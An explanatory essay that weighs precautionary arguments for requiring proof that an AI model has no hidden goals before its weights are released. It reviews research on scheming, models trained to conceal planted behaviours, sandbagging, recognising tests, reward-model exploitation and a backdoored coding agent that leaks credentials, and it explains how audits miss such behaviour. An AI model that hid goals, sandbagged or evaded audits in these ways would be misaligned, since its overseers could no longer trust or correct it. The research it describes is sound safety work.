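# Must developers prove an AI model has no hidden goals before releasing its weights? Precautionary objections and replies

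## What is the requirement, and why is it called precautionary?

The no-hidden-goals requirement is a proposed rule that would let developers release an advanced AI model's weights to the public only after showing that the model has no harmful hidden goal. A hidden goal is an objective that steers the model's behaviour in some circumstances but doesn't show in its ordinary behaviour under testing. Lawyers and philosophers call rules like this precautionary because they restrict an activity before anyone has established that it does harm. Critics have attacked such rules for decades, mostly in disputes about chemicals, crops and medicines. How far their criticisms apply to AI depends on details that a one-line statement of the rule leaves open.

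### Weights and release

A trained AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. Larger models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of the evidence on AI risks, lists seven levels at which developers can share a model. The first four are closed, meaning that the weights stay with the developer. At the first level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through an application. At the third, outside programmers can call it through an interface to the developer's servers, and at the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. Open-weight release begins at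 the fifth level, where anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The last two levels add the training data and code. Few developers go that far, so most models called "open source" are strictly only open-weight.

At the fifth step, a developer gives up the power to correct a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Sites that host models can delete their copies, which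 stops many casual users. But anyone who has saved the file can keep running it or post it elsewhere, and nobody has to install a corrected version. The developer also cannot monitor the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

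Both sides of the public argument agree that a developer cannot take back weights once they are released. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July defending open models, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Meta, Microsoft and about two dozen other organisations signed it. Anthropic, which develops closed models, replied within days that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", but it opposed a ban on open models and asked instead for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

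### Hidden goals

To say that a model has a goal means that, across varied situations, it acts as though it were pursuing some end. Developers score the model's behaviour during training and adjust the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than writing a goal into the weights directly. The score depends only on behaviour in the situations that training includes, so two objectives that produce the same behaviour in all of them earn the same score, even if the developer intended only one.

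The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small experiment that gives an example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" were the same task, so researchers could not tell from the agent's success there which of the two it had learned. This is called goal misgeneralisation. A related fault, goal misspecification, occurs when the score used in training is a poor measure of what the developer wants. In one case, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without improving the answers.

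Better scoring removes only the second fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had learned to follow a partner and kept following one that led it the wrong way, even while receiving negative rewards for doing so. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) states the problem formally. Training that approximately maximises average reward can leave the wrong goal in place, because the situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour may be too rare to affect the average much. In theory, this can be ruled out by training that minimises expected regret (the shortfall from the best attainable score) in the environment where it is largest. In practice, the methods tested were more robust but did not always reach the theoretical optimum, and the tests used simple grid worlds, not anything close to a large language model.

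The coin agent's goal went unnoticed because nothing in the training levels revealed it, not because the agent concealed it. A model that could tell a test from real use and behaved well only in the test would be more worrying. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) reserves the word "scheming" for cases like this, in which a system has a goal that conflicts with the intentions or interests of its developers or deployers and conceals that goal from human oversight. "Hidden goal" covers both the coin agent and the scheming model, because both would pass a developer's ordinary tests.

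Researchers can build such models on purpose. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models to test methods of alignment auditing, the systematic search for undesired objectives in a model. Each model has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, which it does not admit to when asked directly. The researchers had to train the models to deny these behaviours in a separate step because many at first disclosed them readily. AuditBench is therefore evidence that a model can carry a concealed disposition, but not that ordinary training produces one. Someone could also plant a hidden goal for purposes other than research. Casper and colleagues point out that many people often contribute to an open model, which gives a single contributor more chances to insert harmful behaviour.

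Hidden goals are a separate danger from misuse. In misuse, a person directs the model to do harm, perhaps after fine-tuning away its safeguards, and the model complies. A hidden goal would be dangerous even if every user were honest. We can infer little about one danger from evidence about the other, since a model with no hidden goal could still be of great help to a criminal. The requirement addresses only hidden goals, whereas much of the worry about open weights concerns misuse. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but deliberately leave out loss of control (roughly, when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer steer it), because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That is a fair statement of the evidence, though it is in slight tension with their own remark that the host of a closed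 model can fix a flaw everywhere at once and the publisher of an open one cannot.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Most of the properties showed some positive signs, but no study gave strong reason to think its results would hold outside the laboratory. The review also covers models only up to mid-2025, which newer systems have since overtaken. The reviewers conclude that weak evidence of a possibly irreversible harm is a reason to investigate further, and they cite the precautionary principle in support. Some versions of the principle support only modest demands like this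 one, while others support much stronger ones, such as forbidding the release of weights in the meantime.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle goes back to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* of German environmental policy in the 1970s. Versions of it now appear in at least fourteen international documents, and their wording varies a good deal. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted in 1992, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage that could be serious or irreversible. This is the standard example of a weak precautionary principle, because it removes one excuse for inaction without obliging anyone to act.

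The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is the usual example of a strong precautionary principle. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even where science has not fully established cause and effect. It also states that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". It does not require the threat to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), the legal scholar Noah Sachs defends strong precaution but, unlike the statement, reserves it for serious threats, on the ground that bans and restrictions are too expensive to use against trivial ones.

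Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, accepts the weak version. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything. He argues that the strong version is paralysing. He also reports that another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, divides the principle more finely, into four versions. Stewart was writing about environmental regulation; the last column below applies each version to open weights.

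| Stewart's version | What it asks | Applied to open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Scientific uncertainty about a risk of substantial harm does not rule out regulation. | A government may regulate release although nobody has shown that hidden goals do harm. |
| Margin of safety | Regulators hold the activity below the level at which studies have found or predicted adverse effects. | Developers may publish only models well short of the abilities that would make a hidden goal dangerous. |
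| Best available technology | Those engaged in an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm must use the best available technology, unless they show that it presents no appreciable risk. | Developers must audit with the best methods there are, and may then publish. |
| Prohibitory | Regulators prohibit such an activity, unless those in favour of it show that it presents no appreciable risk. | Developers may not publish until they have made that showing about hidden goals. |

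The no-hidden-goals requirement is an example of the fourth version. The activity is publishing the weights. The potential for harm is uncertain, since nobody knows whether a particular model has a hidden goal or what would result if it did. The response is to prohibit release until the developer shows that the model has no hidden goals. The third version would also make developers search for hidden goals, but an inconclusive search would not stop the release.

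*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for releasing open models in tiers, includes a prohibition of this kind: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." It is mainly concerned with misuse. It also calls for concrete, testable safety criteria and accepts that a careful approach may not guarantee perfect safety. So a flat prohibition can have a fairly modest standard for lifting it.

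### Default, burden and standard

That sentence combines three separate choices that people who argue about precaution often confuse. The first is the default, or what happens while the question is open. Sachs describes strong precaution as placing a "hold" on the activity, which here means the weights stay unpublished for now. The second is the burden of proof, or who must make the case and therefore loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The third is the standard of proof, or how strong that case must be.

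A legislature can set each of these independently. For example, it could make every developer wait ninety days while a regulator looked for hidden goals, and allow publication if the regulator found none. Release would be on hold by default, but the government would bear the burden of proof. Existing laws differ in the same ways. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as Sachs describes it, a chemical may be sold unless the Environmental Protection Agency proves an "unreasonable risk". New medicines can't be sold until they are approved, and their makers must supply the proof. Neither arrangement requires anyone to show that there is no risk.

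The Wingspread Statement assigns the burden of proof but doesn't specify the standard of proof. Sunstein remarks that everything depends on what the party with the burden must show. Sachs lists some possibilities: the proponent might have to prove that there is no substantial risk, that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that the activity will meet safety standards set in advance.

### Three forms of the requirement

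The standard for proving that a model has no hidden goals can take three forms, ranging from strict to mild. Under all three, the developer bears the burden of proof and cannot release the weights until it meets the standard.

- Proof of absence: "The developer may publish the weights once it has established with certainty that the model has no harmful hidden goal."
- No appreciable risk: "The developer may publish the weights once its evidence leaves no appreciable risk that the model has a harmful hidden goal."
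- Bounded risk: "The developer may publish the weights once it has made a reasoned case that the risk from a harmful hidden goal is below the level stated in this rule."

All three forms of the requirement have precedents outside AI. The first, proof of absence, appears in United States Senate testimony on human cloning that Sunstein quotes. The president of Friends of the Earth wanted such activities stopped "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Sachs is sympathetic to strong precaution but rejects zero-risk versions of this sort. The second form is Stewart's prohibitory version almost word for word. For the third, Sunstein notes that the Food and Drug Administration read a statutory ban on cancer-causing food additives as applying only above a risk of one in a million.

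A model can meet one form of the requirement and fail another, as an invented example shows. Suppose everyone agrees that 50 in every 1,000 models of a certain type have a harmful hidden goal, and that an audit catches nine in ten of these and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, the audit passes 955, made up of 950 sound ones and 5 with a harmful hidden goal. A model that passes therefore has about a 0.5 per cent chance of having such a goal. It fails proof of absence, but it satisfies bounded risk if the rule limits that chance to 1 per cent, though not if the limit is 0.1 per cent. Whether 0.5 per cent is "appreciable" depends on how bad the harm could be and on who is judging. With real models, people would also dispute the starting figures.

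An objection can therefore defeat one form of the requirement without defeating another. The objection that nobody can prove a negative, if sound, defeats the form that demands proof of absence, but it doesn't apply to a rule that asks only for a risk below a stated level. The objection that "appreciable" is too vague to apply counts only against the middle form. Objections to the hold, such as that keeping weights closed creates its own dangers, apply to all three forms, but most strongly to the one that the fewest models could satisfy.

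## Can anyone show that a model has no hidden goals?

The quickest objection to the no-hidden-goals requirement is that "you can't prove a negative." If that were sound, no developer could comply, and the requirement would amount to a ban on releasing weights. People who say this may be making a claim about logic, which is simply false. Or they may be making a claim about statistics, about what computers can decide, or about what a saboteur can conceal, none of which is simply false.

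### Logic

The philosopher Steven Hales, in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), calls the belief that no one can prove a negative "flatly, 100% wrong". One of his arguments is that every claim can be rewritten as a negative, so a proof that a claim is true also proves that it is not false. Logicians can also derive the law of non-contradiction, the negative claim that nothing is both true and false.

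That disposes of the slogan but doesn't help a developer much, because the developer has to establish a negative about a particular file. Here another of Hales's examples is more useful. If unicorns had existed, there would be evidence of them in the fossil record. There is no such evidence, so unicorns never existed. A developer could argue in the same way:

1. If the model had a harmful hidden goal, this audit would have found it.
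2. The audit did not find one.
3. Therefore the model has no harmful hidden goal.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The second premise is easy to check, so the dispute is about the first. Whether it holds depends on how much auditors have to search and whether the search would reveal what they are looking for. Anyone can quickly show that there is no elephant in a hotel room, because the room is small and elephants are hard to miss. A gap in the fossil record is weaker evidence that an animal never existed, since many animals leave no fossils. A hidden goal is by definition one that ordinary testing doesn't reveal, so the first premise is false for ordinary testing. A developer who relies on another kind of audit needs separate evidence that it would reveal a hidden goal.

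Hales also considers a Bigfoot believer who, after searchers have combed the world and found nothing, replies that the creature may be in the next stand of trees. Hales answers that observation only ever makes a conclusion probable, whether the claim is positive or negative. People who had seen only white swans thought that all swans were white until they found black ones in Australia. A law that requires certainty about a model's goals therefore requires a kind of proof that observation cannot provide about anything.

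This counts only against requiring proof that a model has no hidden goals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes it as a common misconception that reversing the burden of proof means demanding absolute certainty. On its account, the proponent has to show "to a certain threshold" that the activity is safe.

The Bigfoot comparison overstates how much developers can learn from tests that find no hidden goals. Searching a wood and finding nothing makes Bigfoot less likely to exist, provided that Bigfoot doesn't know where the searchers will look next. A model that can recognise a test has something like that knowledge, so it could hide its goals while being tested.

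### Statistics

Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how much a run of clean tests proves. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, drawn from the same mix of situations as real use, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in at most about 3/*n* of its uses. To see why, let *p* be the fraction of uses in which the model misbehaves. The chance that all *n* trials come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any value of *p* that makes this chance less than 5 per cent, so the borderline value solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the borderline value is about 3/*n*.

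The bound is less comforting than it sounds when many people use a model.

| Clean tests | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Developers can automate tests, so the larger numbers of tests aren't absurd. But the number needed grows in proportion to the number of times the model is used, and no developer knows in advance how often people will run a model that anyone can copy.

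Toxicologists have the same difficulty. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, imagines three chemicals, with a thousand people exposed to each. The first gives 0.5 per cent of them a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so doctors can identify each victim. The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. Statisticians can detect the rise, though they can't tell which patients the chemical made ill. The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 per cent. Each chemical harms about five people, but nobody can distinguish the third one's effect from chance.

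As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, epidemiologists can reliably detect an added risk only if it is at least about a tenth of the background rate. Common fatal diseases have a lifetime risk of about one in ten, so even a sensitive study may miss an added risk of one in a hundred. The tolerable risk of death is usually set at one in 100,000 or one in a million, and hardly anyone proposes more than one in 10,000. An undetected risk could therefore be 100 to 10,000 times larger than the risks people are willing to ignore, which is why Hansson calls it dangerous to move from "no known risk" to "no risk".

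A hidden goal could produce harm of the third kind. All coding models write some insecure code by mistake. If one also inserted a flaw on purpose now and then, it would look to testers like a model that made slightly more mistakes than its rivals. The rule of three doesn't help here, because it applies to failures that testers can recognise.

Hansson suggests two ways to deal with effects that scientists cannot observe directly. One is to understand the mechanism, such as how a substance poisons cells, well enough to infer the effects. The other is to build in a safety factor. For AI models, the first would mean using interpretability research to identify a model's goals from its internal workings, and the second would mean publishing only models that fall well short of dangerous abilities.

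The rule of three also assumes that testing resembles use. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *r* of its tests as tests and behaves well in all of those. If its real failure rate is *p*, testers observe a rate of only (1 − *r*)*p*, so *n* clean tests bound the real rate only at about 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 0.9, ten thousand clean tests give the same bound as one thousand that the model doesn't recognise. If the model recognises every test, clean results can't bound the real rate, however many there are.

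Models can distinguish tests from real use to some extent. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from one or the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since overtaken by newer ones, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The human baseline scored 0.92. These scores are not values of *r*, and a model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in it. Still, a developer who cites a count of clean tests has to explain why recognition didn't affect the count.

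Tests can also mislead when a model conceals nothing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. In "distribution shift", the conditions of use differ from those of the test. For instance, evaluators may put less effort into finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards than its users collectively will. "Black swans" are inputs so rare that evaluators never sample one, but common enough to appear in deployment. The rule of three limits black swans because it bounds the rate of rare failures whatever their cause, but it does not protect against distribution shift.

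### Computability

A more technical version of the objection relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof depends on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method answers this question correctly for every program. Suppose there were a perfect detector for programs that ever send a certain forbidden message. To find out whether some harmless program *P* halts, someone could write a new program that runs *P* and then sends the message. The new program sends the message exactly when *P* halts, so the detector would solve the halting problem. Since no method can do that, no such detector exists.

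The theorem rules out a universal scanner for harmful behaviour, but developers only have to reach a verdict about one model. It doesn't prevent them from proving facts about a particular program, as engineers do when they formally verify software. And if a released model accepts prompts up to some maximum length and calculates with numbers of fixed precision, there are only finitely many possible prompts, so in principle someone could try them all.

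In practice, nobody could test a model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 1,000 tokens, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The obstacle is the size of the search, so a developer would have to find some structure in the model that made checking every prompt unnecessary. An agent that runs in a loop, with tools and a growing external memory, is closer to the arbitrary programs that the theorem covers, though a proof about one particular agent of this kind may still exist.

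The theorem excludes only a checker that always gives a definite answer and is always right, so it also allows one that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a cautious checker would suit a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, who could publish the weights after a "yes" but would have to withhold them after a "don't know". The usefulness of this arrangement would depend on how many sound models got a "yes". No one has built such a checker for large language models.

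### Deliberate concealment

The last version of the objection comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a dishonest trainer of some kinds of model can plant behaviours that nobody can feasibly detect. This is the strongest of the four versions for the cases it covers, because better tests would not help. But the trainer in the proof takes deliberate steps to defeat inspection, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce the same concealment by accident.

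Simpler ways of planting hidden behaviour are already a practical problem. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, in an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the altered model encountered the trigger while working as a coding agent, it handed over the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model.

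The same article describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to use cryptographic signatures to check that a file is the one its developer published. According to the guidance, behavioural testing can establish only how a model behaves, never "what an artifact is". A signature confirms where a file came from, but an exact copy of a model with a hidden goal also has that goal.

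A developer's best evidence that nobody planted a hidden goal may therefore come from outside the model, in records of who could alter the training data, whose weights the model started from, and who had access to it along the way. A company that trained its own model can produce these records, unlike a stranger who downloads the weights. The records provide little evidence about goals that developed without anyone planting them.

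### What audits find

To test whether an audit would find a hidden goal, researchers plant one in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the goal is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, an automated grader that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model that such graders have various faults, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The hidden objective was to give whatever answers a faulty grader would prefer, whether or not the user wanted them. The researchers also trained the model not to admit to this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams with access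 to the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages as an ordinary customer would, did not find it.

So auditors can sometimes find a hidden goal, but one model and four teams are far too few to estimate how often. The result also suggests that the developer is best placed to audit a model before release. Publishing the weights would give outsiders some of the access that the successful teams had, though seldom the training data, but they would get it only after release.

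A later game had a less encouraging result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that "sandbag", or deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only converse with the models couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't estimate a detection rate, because the game used ten models and a single team of auditors, who couldn't repeat it once they knew the answers. They also tried several of the more promising techniques only after the game was over. They conclude that such games are useful for finding out how audits fail, but don't yet provide "quantitative guarantees or a reliable safety case" (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe).

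Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent that can repeat an audit often enough to measure a success rate. For the 56 AuditBench models, they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. The agent submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

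| Models audited | What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| All | Conversation plus the best tool | 58.0% |
| All | Conversation plus "honesty steering" | 22.3% |
| Easiest group | Average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest group | Average across tools | 22.2% |

In the best tool, a second AI model writes many different passages, which the target continues as plain text rather than in the usual conversation format. Honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to make it more candid, did more harm than good because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued false leads. Tools that examine the model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that only prompt it.

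How easily the behaviour could be found depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. The easiest models had been trained on documents describing the behaviour, then trained to give answers that didn't reveal it. The hardest had been trained on example conversations, then explicitly penalised for confessing. On these hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

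Success also depended on the type of behaviour. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. It identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 14 or 15 when it had certain other tools, because those tools prompted it to raise the subject. A second run of the same audit is therefore not independent of the first, since an auditor that tends not to ask about legislation will probably miss the behaviour again.

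These rates partly reflect conditions that favoured the auditor, which had ten guesses and worked from the premise that there was something to find. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. But the auditor was also at a disadvantage because it was a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that better use of the tools would raise the scores.

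Even so, the rates give some idea of how much a clean audit reduces the risk. Of the 1,000 invented models, 50 have a harmful hidden goal. If the audit catches 58 per cent of those instead of 90 per cent, it misses 21, and the chance that a model which passes has such a goal rises from 0.5 to about 2.2 per cent. If it catches 22.2 per cent, it misses 39, and the chance is about 3.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent before the audit. In both cases, a bounded-risk rule with a limit of 1 per cent would block all the models.

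### The unknown miss rate

That calculation applies a detection rate from planted behaviours to goals that arose in training, and nobody knows whether the rate carries over. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it may not. They planted their behaviours by fine-tuning models on a narrow topic, which changes a small part of a model's internal workings in a way that is fairly easy to interpret. A goal that formed gradually over the whole of training could be more spread out and harder to find.

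Tests that use planted behaviours also have a selection effect. Researchers plant behaviours that they can describe in a sentence, because they need a known answer to check the auditor's guesses against. They have no such answer for goals that arise in training, so when an audit misses one, the model passes and nobody records the miss.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that the extra training that stopped the AuditBench models from confessing may matter a good deal. The researchers planted biases about matters such as race, gender and age in a large set of models, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. When the auditor could only converse with a model, its success rate had a strong correlation (0.79) with how readily the model put its bias into words. If this holds more widely, conversational audits work best on models that readily disclose their biases or goals, which are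 the models that worry people least.

The error could also go the other way, because a goal that nobody trained the model to conceal might be easy to find. The coin-collecting agent's mistake, for example, was obvious as soon as someone moved the coin. Planted goals may therefore make audits look better or worse than they are, and there is no sample of naturally arising hidden goals to compare them with.

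*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) formalizes what an audit's findings imply about a model's total number of failures. If auditors find *X* failures and detect a known fraction *p* of those that exist, the true number is about *X*/*p*. Ten discovered failures imply a total of about 20 if *p* is one half, and about 200 if *p* is one in twenty. If nobody knows *p*, the audit gives only an upper bound on how well aligned the model is. The model could be much less aligned than it looks, but not more. This bound applies to audits that add newly discovered failures to a list of known ones. An audit that estimates a success rate from a sample can also make a model look worse than it is, for example by sampling the hardest cases.

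The detection rate may also change as models improve. If it falls with size, which the paper describes as plausible for behaviour selected for evading audits, measured alignment can stay level while true alignment declines towards zero. If detection improves with size, the gap between measured and true alignment can close. In the paper's toy model, true alignment falls from 90.0 to 47.8 per cent as model size increases. This is a possible outcome rather than a forecast, because the toy model assumes that the failures nobody ever detects grow fastest.

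Developers could learn something about *p* by commissioning two separate audits and comparing the results. If both teams find mostly the same problems, there are probably few left, whereas two long lists with little overlap suggest that there are many more. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. But the method assumes that the teams miss things independently, and two teams using the same tools may well miss the same problems. The method also needs problems to compare, so if neither team finds any, *p* remains as uncertain as before.

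### Showing that the model is too weak

A developer might avoid having to show that a model has no hidden goals by arguing that the model couldn't do serious harm whatever its goals were. The requirement concerns harmful hidden goals, and a goal the model has no means of pursuing does little harm. Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument.

First, a red team (people who act as attackers) lists ways that users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the model. The red team then designs simpler proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out anything on the list. The developer fine-tunes the model on those tasks, typically with examples of humans doing them, and shows that it still fails.

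The developer must also defend three assumptions: that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is roughly as good as real adversaries at thinking of ways to cause harm.

It is much easier to show that a model lacks an ability than that it lacks hidden goals. Testers can look for an ability directly, and fine-tuning makes it harder for a model to pass by deliberately underperforming. Clymer and colleagues treat failure after fine-tuning on worked examples as strong evidence of inability, at least for strategies that the examples cover. The argument also suits open weights better than most, since it already assumes that nobody is restraining the model. For a small model with modest abilities, it may be all that a regulator needs.

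Clymer and colleagues' safety argument becomes weaker once people can modify the weights indefinitely. It covers a "deployment window", a fixed period after which the developer has to make the case again. They acknowledge that a red team is unlikely to find the best "scaffolding", the software that gives a model tools, memory and a plan of work. One answer they give is to monitor progress and reassess if scaffolding improves. They also recommend that auditors keep checking whether a case still holds, and revoke the certificate if it doesn't.

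Revoking a closed model's certificate can end its deployment, but if a regulator discovers in the third year after an open-weight release that new scaffolding has made the model dangerous, revoking the certificate won't remove the copies people already have. The developer would therefore have to show on the day of release that the model will stay incapable under every method of fine-tuning, merging and scaffolding that anyone later invents. Some of those later changes might also remove a hidden goal, but the developer can't count on that.

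Rising capability is the other difficulty. An inability argument is available only while it is true, and it stops being true as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move on at that point to control arguments, which say that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the model from causing a catastrophe. After that come trustworthiness arguments, which say that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. (They also describe a fourth kind, which relies on the advice of other AI systems, but those systems must first be shown to be trustworthy.)

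A developer that publishes its weights cannot enforce monitoring on other people's computers. Once its models are too capable for the inability argument, it therefore has to show that they are trustworthy and aren't merely waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that the main arguments for this would probably need fundamental advances in research. The inability argument thus exempts weaker models from the requirement, whose supporters are mostly worried about more capable ones.

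### When neither side can show anything

The developer of a capable model may have a clean audit but not know how often such audits miss hidden goals. No evidence could prove that hidden goals are absent, and this evidence may not satisfy the milder forms of the requirement either. A bounded-risk rule is reasonable in principle because, as Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) point out in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, showing that a risk is below some level takes less information than estimating the risk itself. But a developer who doesn't know how many hidden goals an audit misses has no good basis even for claiming that the risk is below 1 per cent. The objection about negatives therefore defeats the strictest form on logical grounds and, given present evidence, is also a problem for the other two when the model is capable.

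Until someone finds a hidden goal in a model, neither the developer nor the people who suspect one can prove their case. A clean audit isn't evidence that a hidden goal exists, and general worries about training apply equally to every model. But a single well-documented discovery could prove the suspicion right, while no single test could prove that the model has no hidden goals.

With the same models and the same audit, which models can be released then depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* observes that where the proponents of an activity must prove that it is sufficiently safe, the advocates of precaution need not prove that it is hazardous. Suppose that the 1,000 invented models are all too capable for an inability argument, and that the available audit catches 22.2 per cent of harmful hidden goals. If developers must show that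 the risk is below 1 per cent, they can release none of the models, including the 950 sound ones. If the government must show that a particular model has a harmful goal, it stops about 11 of the 50 that have one, and developers release the other 39 along with the 950.

Assigning the burden of proof may change what people find out later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proponents who must show safety have a reason to gather information, whereas under "safe until proven otherwise" they may deliberately avoid it. This favours placing the burden on developers, who have the training data and the closest access to the model. But the incentive works only if developers believe that better evidence could win them permission, and few companies would pay for an audit they were bound to fail. With current tests, whoever carries the burden for a capable model will fail to meet it, so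 a legislature that assigns the burden in effect decides whether the weights will be published.

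## What risks come from withholding the weights?

If the developers of capable models can't yet meet the burden of proof, the requirement keeps their weights private. The main risks then come from what people who would have downloaded a model do instead.

### Risk trade-offs

The risk analyst John Graham and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener wrote a book about this problem, *Risk vs. Risk* (1995). They call the danger that regulators set out to reduce the target risk. Any danger that regulators create or increase in doing so is a countervailing risk. Airbags are a standard example. Wiener, in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), cites official American figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm that medical treatment causes.)

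Esty's 1996 review, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, sets out the book's four types of countervailing risk. The last column of the table below applies them to open weights.

| Type | What happens | If developers withhold weights |
|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Some of the target risk comes back. | Would-be users download another open model, which may have a hidden goal too. |
| Risk substitution | The same people face a different risk. | Users come to depend on a few firms that can raise prices or end a service. |
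| Risk transfer | Other people face the same kind of risk. | The developer sells access instead, and its customers use a model that may have a hidden goal. |
| Risk transformation | Other people face a different risk. | Attackers break into a hospital whose security staff had no capable model to help them. |

Esty reports that regulators tend to overlook countervailing risks when those risks are spread thinly over many people or fall outside their remit. An agency responsible only for hidden goals would get the blame for a bad release, but not for a break-in that a withheld model might have helped to stop.

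Wiener thinks it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation did more good than harm, and he says that some claims about trade-offs are "no doubt exaggerated". He advises weighing side effects, rather than ignoring them or insisting on none, so that the reduction in the target risk exceeds the increase in countervailing risks by as much as possible, after allowing for the cost of the analysis.

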